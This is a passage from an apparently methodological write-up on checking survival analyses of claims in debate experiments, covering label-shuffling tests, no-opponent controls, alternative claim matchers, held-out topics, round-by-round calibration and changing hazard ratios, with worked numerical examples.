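|---|---|
| Shuffle the truth labels within each debate and refit the model many times | A chance difference that looks significant because the analysis overstates its precision |
| Have debaters restate their speeches without seeing an opponent | A difference caused by rewriting, not by argument |
| Track the claims again with a different matching method | A difference caused by missed or mismatched claims |
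| Predict losses in debates and topics that played no part in fitting the model | A pattern confined to a few debates or subjects |
| Compare predicted and observed survival in every round | A model that ranks claims well but misjudges how many survive |
| Allow the hazard ratio to change between rounds | An average that hides a fading or reversed effect |

Shuffling the truth labels shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. If many of the shuffled datasets give a difference as large as the real one, the result is weak evidence. Shuffling within each side of each debate also prevents a weak debater from creating the difference. But the test can't detect a labeller who was influenced by the outcome, because shuffling breaks that link too, so the biased difference will still be larger than most of the shuffled ones. Shuffling "ever repeated" labels after they have been calculated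 also won't reveal immortal time bias. As with drift, the analyst has to randomise the sequence of repetitions before calculating the covariate.

The control without an opponent should include both true and false claims, because restating may remove them at different rates. Suppose debaters lose 20% of true claims and 30% of false ones per round in debate, but 10% and 20% when they only restate their speeches. If restating removes claims at the same rates in both settings, the opponent adds a hazard of 11% for true claims (1 − 0.80/0.90) and 12.5% for false ones (1 − 0.70/0.80). These hazards differ by only about 1.4 points, so nearly all of the original 10-point gap would come from restating.

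A second matcher should work differently from the first. The conspiracy study found that drift and lifespan were related at several similarity thresholds, but it used the same embeddings each time, so a systematic error in them could affect the result at every threshold. A debate study that matches claims with embeddings could use a language model that judges entailment as its second matcher, with people checking the cases where the two disagree.

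Holding out whole topics is a harder test than holding out individual debates. Li and colleagues balanced their training and test sets so that both had the same mix of subjects. This makes the comparison between survival models fairer, but it doesn't show how well they would predict failures in an unfamiliar subject. To check that, a debate study could leave every debate on one topic, such as medicine, out of the training set and then test the model on those debates.

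Checking calibration after each round can reveal errors that cancel out by the end. For the claims with hazards of 0.5 and 0.1, a model with a constant hazard of 0.25 predicts 42% survival after three rounds, close to the true 43%, but after round 1 it predicts 75% when the true figure is 70%. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, the basic Cox model predicted survival as accurately as the Weibull model in the first two rounds and less accurately from round 3.

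Changes in the hazard ratio are hard to detect because few claims remain in later rounds. In the example where the ratio falls from 2.00 to 1.49, suppose a study starts with 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims, all independent. The 95% confidence interval would be about 1.73–2.31 in round 1 and 1.13–1.97 in round 4, and the difference between them would fall just short of statistical significance. A study of this size could easily miss the change, so a non-significant test is poor evidence that the ratio is constant.
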